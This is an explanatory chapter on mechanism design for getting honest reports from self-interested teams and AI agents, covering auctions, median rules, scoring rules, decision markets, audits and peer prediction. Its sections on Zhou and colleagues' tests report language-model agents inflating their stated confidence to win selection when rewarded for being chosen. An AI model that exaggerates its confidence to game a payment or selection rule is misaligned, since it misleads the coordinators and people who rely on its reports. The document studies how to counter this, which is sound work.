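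Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested a VCG auction with one item and three bidders. The bidder with the highest value, 90, should bid 90 and pay the second-highest bid. One Llama model did so in all 30 trials. A smaller Llama model bid exactly 90 only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100, though the right bidder still won every time. Albayaydh and Zhao rightly conclude that strategyproofness doesn't automatically carry over into model behaviour. But if the other bidders stayed near their values of 40 and 65, the smaller model lost nothing by its errors, which look more like imprecision than an attempt to cheat.

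### Deciding without payments

Often the planner can't charge anyone, since the reporters may have no budgets or the firm may not allow it. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a strict limit on what rules without payments can do. Suppose a rule picks one of at least three options, any of them could win, and reporters may rank the options in any order. The rule is then strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one reporter, chosen in advance, always gets its favourite.

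Voting on projects shows why. Suppose the planner funds whichever of A, B and C gets the most votes and breaks ties alphabetically. North's favorite is A, East's is B and West's is C. If all three vote honestly, the projects tie and A wins. But West likes A least, so it votes for B instead, and B wins. Other voting rules prevent this trick but allow others.

The theorem rules out much less when the planner knows something about what reporters can want. Suppose the planner must choose one stock level for a spare part that all three teams use. Each team has a preferred level and is less happy the further the stock is from it, in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. If the planner asks each team for its preferred level and picks the median, each team does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report.

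| Levels reported | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 100, 130 | 100 | 106.7 |
| 90, 100, 190 | 100 | 126.7 |

A team that wants 130 gains nothing by claiming 190. It could move the median only by reporting less than 100, which would move the stock further from 130. If the planner used the mean, the same team could claim 200 and get exactly 130.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that if a strategyproof rule for such preferences uses only the reported peaks and treats every reporter alike, it is essentially a median. The planner may add fixed numbers to the reports before taking the median. With three teams, it could add 80, 95, 105 and 120. The original reports would still give 100, but the stock could never go above 120, even if every team claimed 190. The rule that lets North choose any production level up to 1,360 is a one-reporter version of this. The planner takes the median of North's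 request, 1,360 and a number lower than any North would request.

The median protects the planner from teams that misstate what they want, but what they want may not be what the planner needs to know. Suppose the teams believe that the firm needs 90, 100 and 110 spare parts. Running out hurts their sales and the firm pays for storage, so each wants 40 more than it thinks necessary. They honestly report that they want 130, 140 and 150, so the median is 140 and the stock is still 40 too high. Subtracting 40 from the median fails for the same reason that subtracting North's 200 units did. The fixed numbers would limit the stock to 120, even in a year when the firm needed 150.

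The median also discards some information when everyone is honest. If three estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors of the same typical size, the median's typical error is about 16 percent larger than the mean's. In return for this modest loss of accuracy, the median protects against one reporter who exaggerates, but not against a bias that most of the reporters share.

### Rating many projects at once

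When reporters share a bias toward exaggeration, the planner can limit how many high ratings each one gives. Suppose North wants money for every project it proposes. If the planner asks about each project separately, North calls all of them excellent. But if about half of North's projects are usually good, the planner can have North rate ten at once and require exactly five high ratings and five low ones. To give a bad project a high rating, North then has to give a good one a low rating, and it would rather see the good one funded.

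Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove a general version. Each reporter faces many independent copies of the same decision and has to use each possible answer as often as it is expected to be true. Reporters then do best by being as truthful as their quota allows. As the number of decisions grows, the loss from having to elicit honest information becomes negligible. The scheme needs no payments, and every equilibrium approaches the intended result. Groups of reporters can't manipulate it, which is an advantage over pivot charges.

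A quota also removes the kind of bias that made North's forecasts worthless earlier. Suppose North sells eight products, and the midpoint for each is equally likely to be anywhere from 600 to 1,400 units. The planner requires North to use each of the forecasts 650, 750, 850 and so on up to 1,350 exactly once. North may want 200 extra units of every product, but it can't raise the total. It can only choose which product gets which forecast, and it does best by giving the highest forecast to the product with the highest demand.

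The quota itself forces some errors. Ten projects that are each equally likely to be good or bad won't always include exactly five good ones, and when they don't, even a reporter who wants to be truthful has to mislabel some.

| Projects rated together | Average number mislabelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 1.3% |

*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) shows that one bound in the original paper was too tight. The theorem holds with a looser bound, and the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

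The scheme fails if the planner has the wrong quota. A new technology could make nine of North's ten projects good in the same year, and North would then have to give four of them low ratings. Adding more projects doesn't fix this, because the theorem requires projects with independent prospects, and these rise and fall together. The planner also has to estimate the usual share of good projects from something other than North's ratings, such as past results.

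The decisions must also be similar in importance. If one bad project would double the manager's staff, North may give it a high rating at the expense of a good small project. Timing can matter as well. If North has to rate projects one by one as they arrive, its last rating of the year is whichever one is left, so that rating gives no information about the project.

The easiest way to cheat is probably to choose what goes on the list. If North wants funding for five projects, it can add five hopeless ones and give all the low ratings to those. The planner would receive ten accurate ratings and still not know whether any of the five favourites deserved the money. It should draw up the list itself, or at least compare North's list with the projects North proposed before the quota existed.

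## Forecasts that decide who gets funded

A planner choosing between projects usually wants to know each one's chance of success, and the people who know best are often those asking for the money. The planner can pay them with a proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast earns the most on average, but a team may care far more about the funding than about the score.

Suppose North, East and West each propose a project, and the planner funds the two with the highest reported chances of success. The teams privately put those chances at 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. The planner pays each team $1,000 minus $1,000 times the squared error of its forecast. For now, suppose the planner also learns how the unfunded project would have turned out.

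West gets no funding if everyone reports honestly, but overtakes East if it claims 0.56. The exaggeration raises West's expected squared error by 0.06², or 0.0036, which costs the team $3.60. If the funding is worth $5,000 to West's staff, they gain far more by exaggerating than they lose. That $5,000 is West's *selection benefit*, meaning what a reporter gains from being funded, chosen or listened to, apart from any payment for accuracy.

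Let *b* be the selection benefit, η (eta) the weight on the score, here $1,000, and *d* the exaggeration that gets the team over the cutoff. The lie gains *b* and costs η*d*² on average, so it pays whenever

*b* > η*d*².

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for AI agents whose stated confidence decides which of them a coordinator listens to. Raising the score weight never fully solves the problem, because West gains the same $5,000 however narrowly it clears the cutoff, while the penalty for a lie is proportional to the square of its size.

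| Exaggeration West needs | Score weight that would deter it |
|---|---|
| 10 points | $500,000 |
| 6 points | $1.4 million |
| 1 point | $50 million |

With a weight of $1 million, no team would gain by exaggerating by more than about 7 points. The planner would misrank only projects of similar quality, which does little harm, but it would pay up to $1 million for each forecast. East also has a reason to exaggerate if it expects West to, because it could lose its place by reporting honestly.

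### When rejected projects leave no result

The planner rarely learns what a rejected project would have done. This is a problem even if the forecaster doesn't care which project wins.

In 1999, Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which forecasters predict what would happen under each option and the planner uses the predictions to choose. The planner then cancels all bets on the other options. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how this goes wrong for a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster to report agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays forecasters for how much they improve on the previous forecast.

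If the forecaster reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the forecaster earns nothing because it didn't improve the wind prediction. If it instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the forecaster earns $111 on average, under the $1,000 Brier payment, for its honest correction to the solar forecast. The forecaster loses no money by lying about wind because nobody tests that claim, but the company has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

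Othman and Sandholm first pointed out this flaw in 2010. They showed that if the planner always chooses an option without randomizing, no scoring rule can ensure that forecasting every option honestly is the forecaster's only best choice.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can restore honesty only by giving every option some chance of being chosen. The planner must then divide the forecaster's score by the probability it had of choosing the option it chose. In the energy example, the company could choose the better-looking option 99 percent of the time and the other one 1 percent of the time. If it chooses the 1 percent option, it multiplies the forecaster's score by 100. The correction to the solar forecast is now worth $111 on average even if the company will almost certainly choose wind, so the forecaster has no reason to lie about wind.

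The drawback is that the planner must sometimes take an option it believes is worse. Chen and colleagues doubt that forecasters would always believe a promise to do this. The payments also vary widely. In the 1 percent of cases where the company tries solar, the forecaster gains or loses about $33,000.

Other designs reduce these drawbacks. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) runs the scheme through trading and finds that forecasters don't need to know the exact odds, as long as they trust that every option could be chosen. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) avoids the lottery in lending decisions by collecting all reports simultaneously. Because reporters don't know what the others will say, they are unsure which decision will follow, and under certain conditions this uncertainty serves the same purpose as the lottery.

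*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has two or more forecasters compete, so that whatever one gains the others lose. The planner picks the option with the most favourable forecast from any forecaster, and in every equilibrium this is the option it should prefer. A forecaster gains from steering the planner towards an easily predicted option only if it predicts that option better than its rivals.

### Selling the adviser a share

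The planner can also ask one adviser to recommend a project and forecast its earnings. Paying for accuracy then biases the adviser towards predictable projects. Suppose one project will certainly earn $10,000 and another is equally likely to earn $50,000 or nothing. The risky project earns $15,000 more on average, but under the $1,000 Brier payment, an honest adviser expects only $750 for recommending it and $1,000 for recommending the safe one.

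In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payments keep an adviser honest when the planner always follows the adviser's recommendation. They find that the planner can reward the adviser for honestly stating the recommended project's average value, but not for forecasting anything else about it, such as how widely the results might vary. Every payment that works amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project.

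Suppose an adviser knows the chances of all three regional projects. The planner offers shares that each pay $1 if the recommended project succeeds. The first share is almost free, and each further share costs a tenth of a cent more than the last. If the adviser recommends North's project, which has a 60% chance of success, it keeps buying until the price reaches 60 cents. It buys 600 shares for $180 and expects them to pay $360, a profit of $180. If it recommended East's project, it would buy 550 shares and expect a profit of about $151. The adviser therefore recommends the best project, and the number of shares it buys reveals the project's chance of success.

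A planner with several advisers must not let any of them profit when the project fails, so it can't let them bet against the project. This removes much of the appeal of ordinary prediction markets. The planner also generally can't pay advisers according to how much their reports changed its forecast.

Shares don't help much if the adviser comes from one of the competing teams. If West recommended North's project over its own, it would gain $55 on its shares but lose $5,000 in funding.

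### Cancelling the reporter's stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies reporters who care about the decision. In his example, a mayor must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and asks a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner for the chance of rain.

Suppose the forecaster gains $200 if the mayor rents the hall, which she will do if the chance of rain is above 40 percent. The forecaster believes it is 35 percent. Under the $1,000 Brier payment, claiming 41 percent costs the forecaster $3.60 on average but gains $200. Boutilier's remedy is to pay the score but deduct $200 if the mayor rents the hall. The forecaster then ends up with only the score whatever the mayor decides, so an honest forecast is best.

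Boutilier proves that any payment that makes honesty the best choice in this setting is a proper score minus the expert's stake in the decision. The mayor can keep her 40 percent threshold private as long as she promises to deduct the forecaster's stake in whatever she decides.

The remedy makes honesty the best choice for teams that report, but some may prefer not to report at all. After the planner deducts $5,000 from West for being funded, West has at most $1,000 left. If West expects to get the funding without making a forecast, it does better to stay silent. To persuade every team to volunteer a forecast, the planner would have to leave each one at least as well off as under its favourite decision. Boutilier notes that a firm's managers can instead require forecasts from their expert employees. Otherwise, he recommends asking experts whose stakes are small or whose interests match the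 planner's.

The planner also has to know the stake precisely. Suppose it deducts $4,950 when the funding is worth $5,000, an error of 1 percent. West still gains $50 from being selected, so with a score weight of $1,000, exaggerating by up to 22 points is still profitable. Boutilier suggests a score that penalizes errors most heavily near the cutoff, because a lie elsewhere doesn't change the decision.

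His model also assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision. That is reasonable for weather, since it rains or doesn't wherever the mayor holds the ceremony, but much less reasonable for a project that never started.

### Audited Pivot Scoring

Zhou and colleagues propose the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, which combines Boutilier's deduction with random checks and a version of the pivot charge described in the previous section. They designed it for AI agents that each submit an item, such as a document or a diagnosis, and state the probability that it is relevant. A coordinator has room for only a few submissions, so it picks those with the highest stated probabilities and gives more weight to the top position.

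Each agent receives

−*G* − *p* + (*z*/ε)(*xy* + η*S*).

**The deduction, *G*,** is the selection benefit that the agent gets from the coordinator's decision. As in Boutilier's scheme, it cancels that benefit.

**The pivot charge, *p*,** is the value the other agents lose because this agent took part, calculated from their own reports.

**The outcome credit, *xy*,** equals *x*, the value of the position the agent received, if its submission turns out to be relevant (*y* = 1), and zero otherwise. An agent that wasn't selected has *x* = 0.

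**The score, η*S*,** is a proper score, here the Brier score, multiplied by its weight.

**The audit factor, *z*/ε,** lets the coordinator check only some outcomes. It audits each submission with probability ε (epsilon), and *z* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by ε keeps the average payment the same as if it audited every submission. If the coordinator audits 30 percent of submissions, it multiplies each audited payment by about 3.33.

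We can apply the scheme to West's lie if the two funded places are equally valuable and a successful project is worth $1,000 in the outcome credit. The figures are averages.

| | West claims 0.50 | West claims 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of being funded | $0 | $5,000 |
| Deduction | $0 | −$5,000 |
| Pivot charge | $0 | −$550 |
| Outcome credit | $0 | $500 |
| Score | $750 | $746.40 |
| Total | $750 | $696.40 |

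West pays $550 because it displaces East's project, which had a 0.55 chance of success, and earns only $500 because its own project has a 0.50 chance. The $50 difference is the value lost by funding the worse project, and it raises the cost of the lie from $3.60 under Boutilier's scheme to $53.60. The added cost shrinks in proportion to the gap between the projects, not the square of the gap, so it remains a useful deterrent closer to the cutoff.

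Zhou and colleagues prove that only an honest report maximizes the agent's average payoff, whatever the others report, and that exaggerating by *d* always lowers that payoff by at least η*d*². They first show that, after the deduction, the pivot charge and outcome credit make the agent want the decision with the highest total value, calculated from its own true belief and the others' reports. The coordinator picks that decision if the agent is honest, but many other reports might lead to the same one. In one case, without the score, an agent that believed 0.165 could have reported anything from 0.01 to 0.36 and received the same payoff. Adding the score makes 0.165 the only best report.

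The theorem depends on several assumptions, some of which would be hard to meet in a firm.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The planner controls the selection benefit and knows its exact size in the same units as the payments | A manager expects a funded project to lead to promotion |
| The project is fixed before the team reports | A team redesigns its project to suit the payment formula |
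| Each project has a verifiable success or failure | A project half succeeds |
| The total value is the sum of the projects' separate values | Two projects compete for the same customers |
| Every project may face an audit, including rejected ones, and neither reports nor outcomes affect its chance of one | Nobody can tell how a rejected project would have gone |
| Reporters care only about their average payment | A team dislikes risk |
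| Reporters care only about the current round | A team wants to protect next year's budget |

The tie-breaking rule must also be fixed in advance. The scheme doesn't protect against collusion, and the planner may have to put in money.

The audit requirement suits some tasks much better than others. A person can judge whether a rejected document was relevant by reading it, but the planner might have to run a rejected sales project to audit it, which is the same drawback as in Chen and colleagues' lottery.

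### Tests with language models

Zhou and colleagues tested the scheme on 200 web-search queries. For each query, six agents competed for two places. Two agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four on smaller Qwen3 models. The researchers fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payment rules.

When agents were rewarded only for being selected, their stated confidence was 0.218 higher on average than when they were just asked again. Of the agents whose initial confidence was below the cutoff, 95.8 percent now reported enough confidence to cross it. Adding a Brier score reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed. These models responded strongly to the payments without help calculating them, and the score alone was too weak to prevent exaggeration, as the threshold argument predicts.

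In a second test, the models could use a calculator that listed the average payoff from each permitted report. It didn't mark the best one, and the models still made the final choice. "Simple compensation" in the table is Boutilier's method with random audits added. His method deducts the selection benefit and pays a score.

| Payment | Average change from initial confidence | Reports crossing the cutoff | Same selection as the initial beliefs |
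|---|---|---|---|
| Score without compensation | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Simple compensation | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both compensated schemes nearly removed the distortion. But the models could see their own initial confidence and their rivals' reports, and under these schemes the calculator showed that an honest answer had the highest payoff. The test therefore mainly shows that models can follow a table of payoffs. With the uncompensated score, the average distortion was 0.325 with the calculator and 0.225 without it, so a planner shouldn't rely on its agents failing to notice when lying is profitable.

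Simple compensation reproduced the honest selection more often than Audited Pivot Scoring and kept reports closer to the initial beliefs. It also led models to choose a report with the highest payoff 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent under Audited Pivot Scoring. Audited Pivot Scoring had slightly more accurate forecasts and fewer reports that crossed the cutoff. For a planner that knows the selection benefit exactly, simple compensation looks like the better starting point.

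The argument for the more complicated scheme is that it handles errors better. Zhou and colleagues replaced the models' final choices with software that picked the report with the highest payoff. Without errors, both schemes worked perfectly. When the researchers added random errors to the payoff calculations, the selection changed in 18.6 percent of cases under simple compensation and 11.2 percent under Audited Pivot Scoring. Simple compensation matched the lower rate only when its score weight was about eight times as large, which increased the score payments by the same factor.

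The researchers ran the same kind of simulation on 50 database faults, with six specialist agents competing to have two diagnoses passed on. Audited Pivot Scoring met the benchmark's standard for a successful diagnosis 90.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.7 percent for a score without compensation. Simple compensation again did as well as Audited Pivot Scoring when the software made no errors.

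Honest and accurate probabilities still don't guarantee a good selection. When the agents in the search task discussed their beliefs before reporting, their average squared error fell from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the selected documents fell from 0.453 to 0.364 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. This can happen, in an extreme case, if North, East and West all report 0.55, the average of their true chances. Their forecasts would be right on average but would give the planner no way to choose between them.

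### Small errors and rare audits

In the simulation, a 5 percent error in the assumed selection benefit reduced the share of cases that reproduced the honest selection from 100 percent to 46.5 percent under Audited Pivot Scoring, and to about 15 percent under simple compensation.

The threshold condition helps explain the difference. The selection benefit and the score weight were both 1, so when the planner underestimated the benefit by 5 percent, an agent had 0.05 to gain. Under simple compensation, that makes exaggerations of up to 22 points profitable. Under Audited Pivot Scoring, an agent that gets the second position, worth 0.63, by exaggerating also has to pay for the better submission it displaces, so only exaggerations of up to about 7 points are profitable. If the planner overestimates the benefit, agents near the cutoff instead gain by understating their chances, because this avoids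 the deduction.

A planner can estimate what a project is worth to an AI agent within 5 percent if it sets the agent's rewards itself and the agent wants nothing else. It is very unlikely to be able to do this for a human team, so it would do better to reduce the team's benefit from being selected, for example by not tying bonuses and promotions to whether a project gets funded, than to rely on estimating that benefit.

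Rare audits leave the average payment unchanged but make individual payments much more erratic. Compared with auditing every submission, auditing only 10 percent multiplied the variance of payments by 15.4 in the search task and by 30.1 in the database task. At the 10 percent rate, the coordinator audited nobody in more than half of the rounds.

If North honestly reports 0.60 and gets funded, it still owes a pivot charge of $500 after the deduction cancels its selection benefit. With 10 percent audits, North has a 90 percent chance of getting nothing back. When it is audited, it receives $18,400 if the project succeeds and $6,400 if it fails. North gains $860 on average, but a team with a small budget could run out of money before its first audit. The planner can reduce this risk by letting teams run up a debt and settling accounts after many projects, though the theorem covers only reporters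 who treat each round separately.

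## Checking reports against outcomes and records

An *audit* compares a report with evidence that the reporter doesn't control. In Audited Pivot Scoring, random audits determine when the planner pays out a score. A planner can also use audits without a scoring formula, by threatening a penalty for false reports.

The planner can check the evidence before it decides, for example by phoning the customers behind North's forecast. It can check the outcome afterwards by comparing the forecast with actual sales. It can also keep a record of each team's past accuracy and use it to decide how much weight to give the next report. Checking evidence first can prevent a bad decision, but it takes time. Checking outcomes takes less work because the firm counts its sales anyway, but by then it has already made the stock.

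### How many reports to check

Suppose a false report gains North $10,000 if nobody checks it. If the planner does check, North loses that gain and pays a $40,000 penalty. Let *g* be the gain, *F* the penalty and *a* the share of reports that the planner checks. A lie then earns North (1 − *a*)*g* − *aF* on average, which is no better than honesty if

*a* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F*).

Here that is 10/50, or one check in five. With a $90,000 penalty, one in ten would be enough.

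At a checking rate of exactly one in five, North neither gains nor loses by lying, so the planner should check slightly more often. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that indifferent reporters do whatever is worst for the planner. It proves that an exactly optimal audit policy then doesn't always exist, though the planner can get as close to the optimum as it likes.

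Larger claims usually need to be checked more often. Suppose the planner gives $10,000, $20,000 or $40,000 to teams with small, medium or large needs, and a team caught lying repays its budget plus $40,000. A team with small needs gains $10,000 by claiming medium ones and risks $60,000, so the planner has to check one medium claim in six. The same team gains $30,000 by claiming large needs and risks $80,000, so the planner has to check three large claims in eight. It doesn't need to check small claims.

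In Das and colleagues' model, the reporters entitled to the least are the first to lie, and when checks are expensive, the best policy may leave some of them lying. Das and colleagues also find that, with many small reporters, the planner gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after it sees the mix of claims, so it can announce the rates in advance.

The planner can also reduce the gain from lying by changing how it divides the money. Suppose it has $2.1 million. North has good uses for $500,000 but would happily spend more, and East and West can each use $1 million. If the planner divides the money in proportion to claims, North gets $420,000 if it reports honestly and $700,000 if it claims $1 million. Under a rule called constrained equal awards, every team gets the same amount, except that no team gets more than it claimed. North then gets $500,000 if it reports honestly and $700,000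 if it lies. Its gain from lying falls from $280,000 to $200,000, and with a $600,000 penalty, the audit rate needed to deter the lie falls from 32 to 25 percent. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) proves that this rule needs the fewest audits on average when each claim is either high or low and checks are perfect.

### Capped penalties and honest failures

Firms often can't impose large penalties. If the planner can take back at most $8,000 of the $10,000 North gains by lying, North still keeps $2,000 even if the planner checks every report.

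When the penalty for lying is limited, the planner has to make honesty more attractive. Suppose several teams want one prize, and a winner caught lying loses only 60 percent of the prize's value. A weak team that lies and wins keeps the other 40 percent, so to keep weak teams honest, the planner has to give them at least 40 percent of a strong team's chance of winning. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) find that with many teams, the best rule shortlists every team above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist. With few teams, the highest claim wins, but the planner limits how high or low a claim can be.

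Outcomes create a different problem, because a failed project doesn't prove that anyone lied. Suppose the planner funds projects that claim at least an 80 percent chance of success. A funded team gains $10,000, which it keeps even if the project fails, but it pays a $40,000 penalty if the planner checks and finds that the project failed. If a check could reveal a lie, checking a quarter of projects would be enough to deter lying. But a project with a true chance of 50 percent fails only half the time, so the planner has to check half of projects to deter that team. To deter a team whose true chance is 70 percent, it has to check 83 percent. At that rate, an honest team with an 80 percent chance pays about $6,700 in penalties on average, two-thirds of what it gains from funding.

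In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) require that an honest reporter never receive a grade below its true competence, whatever the others report. They point out that some people misreport by mistake even when honesty is in their interest. They also find that noisy checks make the problem much harder, and they use proper scoring rules to deal with this. A planner that can see only outcomes should probably use proper scoring rules too, and penalize reporters only when it can see what they knew.

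### Checking only when it can change the decision

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) works out when a check is worth paying for. Suppose North runs a project with the firm's money and owes the firm part of the earnings, but only North sees what the project earned. If nobody checks, North will report whichever figure requires the smallest payment. Every unchecked report must therefore require the same payment, say $60,000. The planner checks the books only if North says it earned too little to pay that amount, and then takes less. An ordinary loan works the same way, with bankruptcy serving as the check.

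Townsend also showed that checking low reports at random can be better than checking all of them. If the planner can impose a loss the reporter fears enough, checks can be extremely rare. That result depends on honest reporters never failing a check.

Often the planner can't charge anyone. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider a planner that has one item to give away and can't exchange money with the reporters, but can pay to check a reporter's true value. Suppose three divisions of a firm, North, East and West, all want the same budget. The value to the firm of giving the budget to any one division is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100,000. Checking one division's value costs $8,000.

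The best rule favours one division, say North. If neither East nor West claims more than $40,000, North gets the budget and the planner checks nobody. Otherwise, the planner checks whichever of the three divisions claims the most, and gives it the budget if the claim is true. East and West can't gain by exaggerating, because neither can win without a check. North's claim matters only if East or West has claimed more than $40,000, and in that case North can't win without a check either.

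The $40,000 threshold is the point at which a check just pays for itself. If the better rival is worth $40,000, the better of that rival and North is worth $58,000 on average. After an $8,000 check, that leaves $50,000, which is what North is worth on average without a check. More expensive checks raise the threshold:

| Cost of a check | Rival's claim that triggers one | How often the planner checks | Average net value, favoured-agent rule | Always checking the top claim |
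|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $40,000 | 84% | $67,600 | $67,000 |
| $18,000 | $60,000 | 64% | $60,200 | $57,000 |
| $32,000 | $80,000 | 36% | $53,200 | $43,000 |

Giving the budget to North without ever checking would be worth $50,000. So when checks are cheap, the rule barely improves on checking the top claim every time, and when they are expensive, it barely improves on not checking at all. It can also give the budget to North for a project worth $5,000 when East has one worth $39,000.

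The planner should favour the division with the best prospects, the least uncertainty or the most expensive check. *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) gives a simpler proof that the best rule has a threshold. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak, Kocyigit, Kuhn and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to planners that don't know how likely each value is.

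The rule assumes that checks are perfect and that the divisions' values are independent of one another. The planner also has to keep its promise to check. Once it expects every claim to be honest, each check looks like a waste of $8,000, but if it starts skipping checks, every division will claim $100,000.

### Weighting reporters by their record

A record of past accuracy makes a team's later reports more useful, even if the planner never punishes anyone. The planner should first subtract any steady bias, unless the team would respond by adding it back. It should then allow for how hard each team's market is to predict, for example by comparing the team's errors with those of a simple forecast based on past sales.

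Suppose North's sales team and its account managers both forecast the same demand, with typical errors of 50 and 100 units. If their errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the square of each group's typical error, so the sales team gets 80 percent and the account managers get 20 percent. The combined forecast has a typical error of about 45 units. A plain average has a typical error of about 56, which is worse than using the sales team's forecast alone. Ten quarters of data can estimate a typical error only to within about 25 percent, so the planner should start near equal weights and move away from them slowly.

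A good record on small matters is weak evidence of what a team will do when the stakes are high. An honest team and a team that plans to lie only when it can gain a lot will both report small matters accurately, so the planner can't tell them apart even after 50 such reports.

Suppose being believed is worth $1,000 a quarter to North, and its manager expects to stay for another 12 quarters. If the planner will never trust North again after catching it in a lie, the penalty is $12,000. The audit formula then gives a checking rate of 4 percent for a lie that gains $500 and 81 percent for one that gains $50,000. The planner should therefore set its audit rate by what is at stake now, however good the record is. It should also check more often as a manager nears retirement, because the manager has less future trust to lose. For AI agents, the planner should keep the record under the division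 that runs them, because the division could otherwise replace a discredited agent with a new one.

### How much a short report leaves to read

The amount of checking needed also depends on what the reports leave out. Ao and colleagues calculate how much reading a coordinator still has to do when AI specialists send it accurate but short reports. In their model, each specialist reads one private record and sends one of a few permitted messages. The coordinator can then open full records, which adds to its reading, until it has a plan that is certain to work or knows that none exists.

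In one case, each of 128 tasks needs either a unit of shared capacity or an outside provider of its own. The shared capacity is 32 units short, so the coordinator has to find 32 outside providers by name. Each record has a 60 percent chance of listing an available provider, and that provider is equally likely to be any of six. Each specialist can answer only one yes-or-no question.

| What the coordinator asks | What it learns, on average | Records it still has to read |
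|---|---|---|
| Everyone: "Is provider 1 available?" | 13 usable names | 34.6 |
| Everyone: "Is any provider available?" | 77 records that contain a name | 32.0 |
| 84 specialists the first question, 44 the second | 8 names, and 26 records that contain one | 24.1 |

The reports are equally short and accurate in all three rows. The mixture works best because it gives the coordinator some names immediately and indicates where to find the rest. Ao and colleagues prove that for a broad class of allocation problems, the planner needs only these two kinds of report. If each specialist can choose among three messages instead of two, the best design leaves only 9.5 records to read.

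In a further test on 24 small cases, language models produced a correct plan every time under all three designs. They needed an average of 1.0 extra record with the mixture, compared with 1.5 and 1.6 with the uniform questions.

In another test, a model planned eight assignments from the reports alone and got five right. A second model that reviewed the plans using the same reports also got five right. A reviewer that could open the records got all eight right, after reading 2.25 more records on average. Eight cases is a small sample, but the researchers also calculated that the plans made from the reports were the best those reports allowed, so more thought wouldn't have improved them.

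Passing reports through a chain of agents can lose much more. In the paper's first version, from March 2026, GPT-4.1 mini was tested on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It answered 90.7 percent correctly on its own, 43.5 percent through a relay of three agents and 22.5 percent through a relay of five, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

None of these agents had a reason to mislead, but a team with something to hide could use the same length limit to leave out whatever hurts its case. The planner should therefore ask its own questions instead of requesting a summary, and keep the right to inspect the records.

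### Checks that need no cooperation

A planner can also check an estimate against the outcomes of similar projects, which requires no further information from the reporter. This is called reference class forecasting. In the UK, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires promoters of transport projects to raise their cost estimates by a percentage based on past overruns. It lists both strategic behaviour and optimism among the possible causes of those overruns.

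| Type of project | First business case | Second | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| Stations and other buildings | 70% | 48% | 44% |
| IT systems | 69% | 50% | 42% |

A rail project with a first estimate of £100 million therefore enters the cost-benefit comparison at £156 million. The uplift affects only that comparison. The department sets budgets and contingency funds from an analysis of each project's own risks.

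The percentages come from a 2020 report by Oxford Global Projects, which also concluded that reference class forecasts are more accurate than conventional estimates. The Department for Transport also cites more independent support, including a study of 420 building projects in Turkey in which the method improved cost forecasts, most clearly at early stages.

Uplifts haven't solved the UK's problem with project costs. The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026) concluded that costs still get relatively little attention and need to be challenged more rigorously. It also called for formal evaluations of what finished projects cost and achieved, which would give future reference classes better data.

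A reference class leaves out what the reporter knows about its own project. The Department for Transport therefore accepts a lower uplift if the promoter has good evidence, such as a large set of similar schemes and independent verification of the costs. The department decides the final uplift, and a particularly novel project may need a higher one.

The British method also starts from the promoter's own estimate. A road promoter who wants a project to look as if it costs £100 million can submit a first estimate of £68 million, which the uplift then raises to £100 million, just as North could add back whatever the planner subtracted. The planner can avoid this by predicting the cost from facts that are hard to misreport, such as the length of the road and the cost per mile of past roads.

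## Scoring reporters against one another

Some reports can never be checked against an outcome or a record. Suppose the planner wants to know whether a supplier gives good service. North and East have both dealt with the supplier, but no sales figure will ever show whose opinion is right. *Peer prediction* means paying a reporter according to how its report relates to the reports of others.

The simplest version pays North whenever its report agrees with East's, which discourages North from reporting unusual opinions. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example that fits the supplier. The supplier is equally likely to be good or poor, and a team comes away satisfied 85 percent of the time if it is good and 45 percent of the time if it is poor. If North is dissatisfied, there is still a 54 percent chance that East is satisfied, so North earns more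 on average by claiming to be satisfied.

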